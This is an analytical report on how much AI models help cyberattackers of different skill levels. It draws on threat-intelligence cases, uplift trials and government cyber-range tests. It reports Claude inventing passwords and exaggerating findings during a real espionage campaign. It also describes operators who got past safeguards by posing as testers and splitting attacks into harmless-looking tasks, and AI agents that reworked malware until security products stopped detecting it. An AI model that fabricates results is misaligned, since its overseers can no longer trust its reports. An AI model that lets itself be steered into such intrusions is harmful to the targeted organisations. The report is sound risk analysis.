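The best-documented example of a state group handing most of its work to AI is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful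 intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities.

The operators had built a system around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and no job looked malicious by itself. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept written records so one operator could pick up where another had stopped. Anthropic believes the group passed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their goals.

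Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the choice of which data to take and keep. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, which extracted a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to 20 minutes.

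Anthropic derived its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, including peaks of several operations per second, so it is closer to a share of actions than to a share of the time people would have needed. Anthropic also could not see work done outside Claude, such as building the system, briefing the operators or reading the results. The five- to tenfold speedup that the formula gives for this estimate is therefore unreliable. The time operators spent is a more useful measure. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour run could in principle supervise 24 runs at once, and one who spends 20 minutes on each six-hour extraction could supervise 18. These are upper limits, but they suggest that the main gain was in the number of operations.

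Claude's errors kept the group well below those ceilings. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

There are good reasons to be sceptical of the account, for which Anthropic is the only source. The report names no victim, does not set out the evidence for blaming China, and contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other security companies look for the same attackers. It also gives no method for calculating the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The success rate was low, and readers cannot calculate uplift without knowing how many of the 30 organisations the group could have entered by hand. Anthropic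 also sells the product it describes and recommends AI for defence, so the warning by Hughes and colleagues about security companies' incentives applies here as well.

However, the report includes details that reflect badly on Anthropic, such as the invented passwords and how easily the operators fooled Claude. Its broad claim, that a state group used agents for much of an intrusion, has since become easier to believe, but the precise share of the work it attributes to them is much less credible.

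The campaign is weak evidence for the third kind of gain, because the group relied on standard, freely available testing tools and put its own effort into connecting them. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, so a test based on novices would not have measured how much Claude helped it.

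### State groups in the reports of 2026

Google and Microsoft can see state groups from other angles because they run their own AI services and investigate break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. But the February 2026 edition reported that, despite such experiments, state groups had not yet been seen to achieve breakthrough abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

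Most of the observed uses of Gemini were office work in support of espionage. APT42, an Iranian group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to reply. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used it to research defence companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid. One Chinese group consulted Gemini several days a week throughout its attacks, though the model refused requests that broke Google's rules.

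Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) similarly found that people still chose the objectives and targets and decided when to use malware, while AI removed much of the labour in between. Its main example is North Korea's scheme to place its IT workers in foreign companies under false names. AI helps them invent identities, alter photographs, disguise their voices in interviews, and then answer colleagues' emails and technical questions well enough to keep the job. The scheme existed before language models, so the gain is that a group can sustain more false employees for longer. Microsoft had seen state groups and other attackers experiment with agents, but not at scale, because the agents were unreliable and risky for the attackers to use.

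The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports more ambitious uses of AI. A suspected Chinese group used agents, with little human oversight, to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google judged that the resulting arsenal would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

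APT45's case is hard to classify as throughput or capability uplift. Its members could presumably analyse any one of the flaws, but Google doubts that they could have handled the whole collection without AI. The same edition describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes somebody developed with AI. Google inferred AI's role from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. The exploit came from criminals who had planned to use it against many victims at once, so the first skilled attackers caught with this ability were not a state group, though state groups may be better at avoiding detection.

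Anthropic's September report describes a group, GTG-20006, that Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents also monitored whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies down by detecting their tools, which forces them to spend time making new ones. Anthropic writes that, "at least in theory", the burden falls back on the defenders if agents can do that work unattended.

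All the September hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards against it.

### Whether states need the help

The simplest objection to counting any of these gains as dangerous is that states already have the capabilities. This is nearly true of the third gain for the top few intelligence agencies, since an organisation that can mount an OC5 operation has little to learn about hacking from a commercial model.

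But an agency that can carry out an operation can still run only so many of them. RAND's estimate of more than 100 OC4 operations a year for a top cyber nation, at 100 people each, implies at least 10,000 person-years of skilled work. If AI doubled what each person could do, such a state could run another 100 operations without recruiting and training another 10,000 people. The objection also assumes that every state is a top cyber nation. A government with a few dozen competent hackers and nobody who can find zero-days could gain a new ability from a model like the one GTG-10007 used.

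The reply works only if skilled labour limits the number of operations. The limit may instead be political permission, the supply of targets worth spying on, or the number of analysts who can read the stolen data, in which case freeing skilled labour would not lead to more operations. The number of analysts looks like the weakest of these limits, since GTG-1002 had Claude sort the stolen data before any person saw it. Political permission is harder to judge from outside. An espionage service that gets ten times as much material may be satisfied and never ask to attack a power grid.

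### Whether states gain less

Another objection is that skilled attackers get less out of the tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' frameworks generally have no thresholds for APTs. It says such groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, but could be capable of great harm. Anthropic offers some support for the idea that they get less value. It claims that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual operators, which would mean that individuals gained proportionally more.

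State groups that run operations through a foreign company's model also leave that company a record of their targets, methods and mistakes, a risk that a careless teenager may not think about. GTG-1002 lost its accounts because of such a record, and its operators had to assume that the record would reach the governments they were spying on. Microsoft's remark about operational risk is consistent with this. Such risks may keep some agencies from using commercial models for their most sensitive work.

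Attackers who improve by a smaller percentage can still add more damage. Suppose a model multiplies the damage a group of amateurs can do by a hundred, from $500,000 a year to $50 million, but adds only 10 per cent to what a state group can do, from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. The amateurs' annual damage rises by $49.5 million and the state group's by $100 million. These figures are invented, and the result could reverse with a weaker state group or better amateurs. Supporting the objection therefore requires an estimate of how much damage each group does without the model, as well as evidence about which group improves more.

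Skill may also increase what a person gets out of a model. The operators of GTG-1002 knew enough to build a system that divided up the work and to throw out the passwords that Claude had made up. A novice who believed every report from Claude would have wasted days on those passwords. This advantage will shrink as agents make fewer mistakes, but for now experts may gain more than the objection implies.

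Public evidence cannot settle how much skilled attackers gain from AI, partly because it leaves out the most careful groups. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary of data on 832 accounts, notes that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. If an agency runs a model on its own computers, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft cannot see its prompts, so any gains it makes do not appear in their reports.

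## Evidence on who gains most from AI help

Threat reports cover only detected attackers, and they seldom show what those attackers could have done without a model. Experiments can supply that comparison. Researchers choose the participants, targets and tools, so they can measure how much the same model helps beginners and professionals.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit novices and experts and give everybody the same hacking tasks. Within each group they assign people at random, half to work with the AI model and half without it. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, on average, in talent and motivation, so the model should be the only systematic difference between them. The uplift for each group is its success rate with the model minus its success rate without. An invented trial might produce these results:

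| Group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6 |
| Experts | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 |

With the model's help, novices became six times as likely to succeed and experts one and a half times as likely, but the model added more successes per hundred experts than per hundred novices. Which group gained most therefore depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or differences, and readers can calculate both only if the researchers publish the raw success rates.

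Task difficulty can also hide a gain. If a task is so easy that every expert solves it unaided, their success rate cannot rise, and any uplift will appear only in the time they take. If nobody can solve a task even with the model, the trial will show no uplift for anyone, although the model may have helped people complete most of it. Novices and experts differ so much in skill that a single task is rarely suitable for measuring uplift in both.

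### The trials so far

Meta ran an early study before it released Llama 3 405B, its largest language model of 2024, and reported the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, 31 experienced in offensive security and 31 novices. Each first attempted a hacking challenge with the internet but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed and found no statistically significant uplift for novices or experts, meaning that chance could explain any differences.

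The model may still have helped, because with 31 people in a group, ordinary variation between people can hide a modest gain. Everyone used the model in the second round, after some practice and perhaps some fatigue, so the design could not separate those effects from the model's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned a more rigorous trial from RAND. This was the experiment in which people struggled with practice puzzles despite help from 2025's chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of steps that depend on the ones before (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Only half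 of the participants could use AI models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

The researchers divided people into novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. On the easiest chain, the model raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Both comparisons suggest that novices gained more, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

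A rough calculation shows how little a trial of this size can settle. When a task either succeeds or fails, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap between two groups' uplifts is about

margin = 1.96 × √(sum over the four groups of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is a group's success rate and *n* the number of people in it. Suppose the 157 participants had split evenly, about 39 to a group. The margin could then be as wide as 31 points, while the observed gap between novices and technical participants was 13. A trial with a four-in-five chance of confirming a gap that size might need some 1,850 people.

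Another weakness of the speed figures is that they include only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, they would raise the AI group's average time and make the model look less useful than it was.

The novices gained mostly on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of beginners taking up hacking puzzles with AI agents, also found that the agents helped people get started, by giving them a structured introduction. The study was about learning, so it offers little guidance on how many real systems those beginners could have broken into.

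A novice who gets help at the start of an attack may still fail to complete it. If an attack has ten steps and a model raises a novice's chance of passing each one from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. A trial of 157 people would almost certainly fail to detect this sixfold increase.

Trials can detect large effects on shorter tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on biology questions and coding problems. The models raised accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). This result does not carry over to hacking, because breaking into a network takes much longer than answering a question about viruses.

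There are still few randomised cyber trials, and they omit the most important comparisons. The RAND participants were not professional attackers, so the trial provides almost no evidence about gangs or state teams. They also had only eight hours, while a criminal can take months. Half of those with AI access ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the uplift from a chatbot with its safeguards on, which is the right figure for an ordinary customer but too low for someone who knows how to get round them.

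The models were also old by the time the results came out. RAND published in late May on chatbots that had been the best available the previous August. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, models would have been able to handle tasks nearly four times as long by the time RAND published. Sperisen and colleagues later ran an agent on the same challenges, but without randomly assigned human users. No published trial appears to have tested 2026 agents with both novices and professionals.

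### A hacking contest with two results

A contest in November 2025 offers a weaker comparison between more and less skilled people, but with many more participants. Hack The Box, which runs a platform for practising hacking, held a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Some teams used AI agents under human supervision. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports an analysis of 120 such teams and 958 human-only teams. About 73 per cent of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams.

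AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams across all participants, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. By this measure, weaker teams gained more. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted team.

The results for speed were the opposite, with AI-assisted teams slightly slower on average but the best of them several times faster than the best human-only teams. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall in the same period, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams.

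These findings are compatible. Elite teams could already solve most of the solvable challenges, so AI helped them work faster, while it helped weaker teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed. The contest would be evidence about novices if danger is defined by new abilities, and about experts if it is defined by the pace of attacks.

However, teams in the contest chose whether to register with AI rather than being assigned at random, and those that did may have been keener or better equipped. Hack The Box also judged skill by rank in the contest itself, so a mediocre team that rose in the rankings with AI's help counted as skilled. If the top 5 per cent was taken separately from teams with and without AI, the figures for elite AI teams come from six teams.

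### Tasks graded by human experience

AISI mostly tests models without human users. It grades its hacking tasks as non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert, according to the experience a person would need to solve them. Apprentice tasks need less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically need more than ten years. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, models completed apprentice tasks half of the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert task.

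Progress was quick after that. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. In a later comparison, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it succeeded on 68.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 71.4 per cent. The full set contains 95 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code).

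A model graded at the expert level on a task could replace an expert on that task, but it does not necessarily turn its users into experts. Uplift also depends on who the user is and what they could do without the model. Suppose the task is to find a flaw in an unfamiliar program and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. If anybody can paste in the program and ask for an exploit, a novice's chance of success rises from zero to about 70 per cent, and an expert who would have taken three days alone saves those three days. If the model succeeds only when somebody points it to the right part of the program, the novice's chance stays at zero and the expert still saves most of the time.

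A score of 70 per cent fits both cases, and telling them apart requires knowing how much of the work the evaluators did beforehand. In a test, the evaluators choose a problem with a known solution, set up the tools and supply a large computing budget. An attacker facing a company's network must work out which of its thousand programs is worth examining.

The task level that matters most also varies by user. Novices might gain more from a model that completes apprentice tasks every time than from one that occasionally completes an expert task, since most of the problems that stop them are elementary. Experts have little use for a slightly better way to do elementary work, except to do more of it.

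*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tests whether models from mid-2025 will help with eight attacks that a low-skilled opportunist might try, each split into steps that look harmless separately. A beginner may still need some skill, since they would have to know the steps well enough to split up the attack themselves or find a model willing to do it for them.

### Models that attack alone

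If a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, the user only has to give the order. AISI studies this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks containing computers, services and flaws. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The attacker must explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software.

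AISI used two other ranges in 2026. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. "Zero Energy" is a company network with much stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately build a route through it.

| Range and date of report | Model | Runs that reached the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
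| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to The Decoder, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The rise from three successes to six in May could be due to chance, because ten runs are few. If the true success rate had been the same in both months, a gap of three or more would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The change on Zero Energy, from failure in every run to success in every run, is far too large to be due to chance.

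AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the December results. OpenAI had rated one of the successful models, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity three months earlier. The models began without passwords on an attacker's computer connected to the network. They had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can often use in its place.

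The evaluators gave the models an objective but no method. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, amounts a novice could pay.

### What the simulations leave out

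In The Last Ones, the model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI notes that its ranges at that time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI judges that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to, but "cannot say for sure" how it would do against well-defended ones.

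Zero Energy closed part of this gap because its computers ran automated security software. But nobody monitored or responded to the alerts, and the evaluators had switched off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well with the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, while most real organisations rely on the cloud. The models' safeguards were also off.

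A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this starting position as "assumed compromise". The next version of the range will include starts from both outside and inside the network. Until then, the results provide little evidence about whether these models can get into a hardened company from the internet.

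Some of the omissions may make the test harder than a real attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

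AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A novice and an expert who gave the same setup the same objective would presumably have got the same result. But AISI added that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and experts are better placed to provide at least two of these.

### Engineers without security training

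In April 2026, Anthropic reported a result with Mythos Preview that comes closer to a novice trial. It said that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on another person's computer, left it working overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

If the account is accurate, the engineers gained a new ability in the strict sense, and at a hard stage of an attack. Finding and exploiting such a flaw is normally a specialist's job, and they seem to have supplied little beyond the request. Novices usually struggle to tell good advice from bad, but that matters much less with an exploit, because they can run it to see whether it works.

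Anthropic's account is an anecdote, though. It does not report how many engineers tried and failed, or include a comparison group using other models. An engineer at an AI company is also far from a typical novice. He can program, knows how to set up an agent, and has colleagues to ask. In the RAND trial he would probably have counted as a technical participant. He also had a model that most people could not buy, and he did not need to hide what he was doing from its developer.

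Anthropic had a commercial interest in a model with a fearsome reputation, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, records one sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and yet its launch brought no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is better evidence of how hard it is to cause one with a capable model than of what the model can do. AISI's tests, which Anthropic did not run, support the claim that Mythos Preview can do expert work, but they don't confirm the story about the engineers.

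### What the user still contributes

Producing an exploit is only one step in committing a crime. The attacker also has to get the model to cooperate, choose a target, gain access, find somewhere to run the operation from, avoid detection and benefit from the result. The attacker's skill can affect all of these steps.

Commercial safeguards affect whether a model will cooperate with a harmful request. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but safeguards are getting harder to defeat. For some kinds of harmful request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. If that trend continues, safeguards will stop novices before they stop experts, and the most capable models will mainly help people who were already skilled.

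Openly released models could undo this advantage, because people who run them themselves can remove the refusals and use the models without a company monitoring them. Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate that open models trail the best commercial ones by four to six months, so they will probably have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Users will still need to own or rent powerful hardware, but they can follow instructions published by more skilled people.

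The ranges do not test the judgement needed to choose a target, because the evaluators choose the target themselves. An attacker who wants money needs a badly defended victim who can pay, while one who wants to cause havoc needs to know which systems others depend on. A model can list possible targets, as Claude did in the 2025 extortion campaign. An experienced criminal is more likely to notice that a company on the list has already had its data stolen by someone else, or belongs to a group that will call the police.

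A novice who buys entry to a network from a criminal group starts roughly where AISI's models did. Sperisen and colleagues saw a related effect in their own tests, when one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had left behind on a target. A beginner with an agent could similarly exploit a break-in that a company had only partly repaired, without knowing who made it. This would work only at companies that other attackers had already reached, while a skilled team can choose its victim and then work out how to get in.

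Infrastructure means the computers, accounts and payment methods behind an attack, as well as the software built around the model, often called scaffolding. Anthropic regards scaffolding as the most durable difference between higher-risk attackers on its service and others. It finds that higher-risk attackers design systems that let a model link the stages of an attack with little human input. Anthropic gave the 2025 espionage campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although it says the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk ones. They were skilled at arranging the model's work rather than at using a wide range of techniques.

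Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team to hide from, so the ability to stay undetected went largely untested. An expert knows which actions security software tends to report and will wait a week if necessary. An agent trained on ranges without defenders may not have learned to wait, and a novice may not think to tell it to. An agent may not need stealth if it can finish before anyone reacts, but 15 hours is long enough for an attentive security team to notice.

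Profit depends on contacts, negotiation and money laundering, and the cases of low-skilled misuse suggest that these are hard to get from a chatbot.

### Equal attackers, or a wider gap

People who expect novices to match experts once AI agents do the work can cite results on RAND's harder challenges. In 2025, people using chatbots failed these challenges whether or not they had technical training. By April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues concluded, the challenges were within reach of anyone who could install Claude Code.

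The opposing view is that experts will always get more from the same model because they give it better goals, tools and corrections. The speed of the elite teams in the Hack The Box contest and Anthropic's findings about scaffolding support this. So do AISI's results on ordinary programming, where the best scaffolding in late 2024 raised the leading models' average success rate on one set of software tasks by almost 40 per cent.

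That last advantage may be temporary. AISI's most recent results in the same report suggest that the gap between models with and without elaborate scaffolding is closing, although AISI cannot tell whether this will last. Scaffolding is also software, so a novice could download an expert's system without being able to build it. Anthropic expects the techniques of high-risk attackers to spread to the wider population.

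Both views could be right about different stages of an attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack for profit has four stages that must all succeed: getting in, taking over the network, avoiding detection and collecting the money. Without AI, an expert has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the network and a 60 per cent chance at each other stage, while a novice's chances are 5 per cent and 20 per cent. An AI agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time at any stage it can do alone, whoever uses it.

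| What the agent does alone | Novice's chance of success | Expert's chance of success | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04% | 10.8% | 270 times |
| Takes over the network | 0.72% | 19.4% | 27 times |
| Gets in, takes over the network, avoids detection | 14.6% | 43.7% | 3 times |
| All four stages | 65.6% | 65.6% | None |

Each step of automation narrows the ratio between the expert's and the novice's chance of success, so novices gain most throughout if uplift is measured as a ratio. Measured in percentage points, or extra successes per hundred attackers, the expert gains more in the second row (8.6 against 0.7) and the third (32.9 against 14.5). The novice gains more on this measure only in the last row, where the agent does everything.

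The 2026 ranges correspond roughly to the second row. In them, agents took over networks, but they were given some or all of the access they needed to get in, and their ability to avoid detection was barely tested. An agent that could also get into a hardened company and evade its security team would move attackers to the third row. There, in this example, the expert's only remaining advantage is in collecting the money, so a novice who wanted only to destroy the network would be as likely to succeed as the expert.

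## Which attackers could cause a catastrophe

Even if AI made novices as likely as experts to wreck a given network, the two groups would not be equally likely to cause a catastrophe, because they also differ in number, in how often they attack and in whether they want to destroy anything.

### Counting severe attacks

The damage formula from Murray and colleagues adds up all attacks, large and small. To study catastrophes alone, one can count only the attacks that cause severe harm. For each class of attacker,

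expected severe attacks per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt is meant to be destructive and succeeds

and the total is the sum over all classes. "Succeeds" here means causing severe harm, which is far harder than breaking in.

In the invented example below, the 20,000 novices all want to cause a disaster, so their chance of success depends only on skill and luck. The 50 state teams mostly want other things, and only 1 per cent of their operations are unrestrained attempts at destruction. A fifth of those attempts succeed.

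| | Novices | State teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 20,000 | 50 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance per attempt without AI | 1 in 10 million | 1% × 20% = 1 in 500 |
| Severe attacks per year without AI | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Effect of AI | Chance rises to 1 in 1 million | Each team runs 4 operations |
| Severe attacks per year with AI | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Severe attacks added per year | 0.018 | 0.2 |

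AI makes the novices ten times as dangerous and the state teams only twice as dangerous, yet it adds eleven times as many severe attacks by the state teams as by the novices. The state teams' increase is 0.2 severe attacks a year. For the novices' 20,000 attempts to add as many, their chance of success would have to reach about 1 in 100,000.

Even if novices' odds of success are now very low, a modest improvement at every step of an attack may be enough to make them as great a worry as state teams. If a catastrophic attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a novice with a 20 per cent chance at each step has overall odds of about 1 in 10 million. At 25 per cent the odds rise to about 1 in a million, and at 32 per cent to about 1 in 90,000.

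No trial could measure such odds directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that novices succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator would have to watch about 300,000 attempts fail. Nobody has counted the novices who want a disaster either, and the example's 20,000 may be far too many, since most newcomers on criminal forums seem to want company or easy money. Governments do not publish how many operations they run or how many they would allow to become destructive. The example also assumes that the state teams' extra operations are as likely to be destructive as the original ones. If AI only lets them spy more, their figure stays at 0.2.

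### Four attacks and their cost

Past attacks give a rough check on these inputs. NotPetya, in June 2017, began with a poisoned update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread by itself and destroyed data. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. WannaCry, a month earlier, also spread by itself, locking files and demanding ransom in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, and the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the damage at $4 billion to $8 billion.

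Criminals carried out the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. In May 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide got in through an old remote-access account, using a stolen password. The gang locked business computers, and the company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, some of which the American authorities recovered. There is no agreed estimate of the wider cost of the fuel shortages.

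Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over some 5,000 organisations. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility on a messaging app, which is weak evidence of who did it. The group's name combines those of three criminal collectives, including ShinyHunters.

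The table compares these losses with $200 billion, the lowest figure that fits OpenAI's phrase "hundreds of billions of dollars".

| Attack | Attacker | Published loss | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | $10 billion | 5% |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | $4 billion to $8 billion | 2% to 4% |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal gang | $4.4 million ransom; no agreed total | Unknown |
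| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Claimed by a criminal group | $2.5 billion | About 1% |

None of the four is known to have caused close to as many deaths as OpenAI's definition requires, either. NotPetya, the most costly, would have had to do twenty times as much damage to qualify. OpenAI may change this threshold as it rewrites its framework.

A lower threshold for catastrophe changes which attackers could cause one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that laws in California and New York set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Measured by total loss, NotPetya, WannaCry and the Jaguar Land Rover attack would all exceed $1 billion, so the attackers would include criminals as well as states. The California law counts property damage from a single incident, however,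 so lost car production might not qualify. No known attack by a complete novice comes near either threshold.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the victim. DarkSide used an ordinary criminal method on Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about half of the US East Coast's fuel. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers lost money because they had no other customer ready to buy their parts. A less skilled attacker who happened to choose such a victim could do far more damage than their skill would suggest, though still far less than $200 billion on the evidence so far.

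The historical record also casts doubt on the invented example's figure of 0.2 severe attacks a year by state teams. No known cyberattack in the past twenty years has caused severe harm as OpenAI defines it. If severe attacks arrived independently at that rate, the chance of twenty years without one would be about 2 per cent. If the true rate is 0.02, because states hold back in 999 operations out of 1,000 rather than 99 out of 100, doubling their output adds only 0.02 severe attacks a year, almost the same as the 0.018 that the novices add. The comparison between the two groups therefore depends mostly on how often states hold back.

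### Why states hold back

A government that could black out another country's cities usually has good reasons not to. The victim might retaliate with cyberattacks or missiles. Most state hacking is espionage, like the GTG-1002 campaign, and destroying a network would cut off the intelligence it provides.

States can also prepare for destruction and then wait. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been hiding in the networks of American critical infrastructure, in some cases for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis. An attacker with this aim would waste its access by causing damage in peacetime.

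Murray and colleagues build such restraint into their risk models. In one scenario, a state group hides in the systems of a large American electricity company until a political crisis, then cuts off about a million customers. It wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without provoking unequivocal retaliation. A successful attack of this kind could do only a few per cent of the damage that OpenAI counts as severe.

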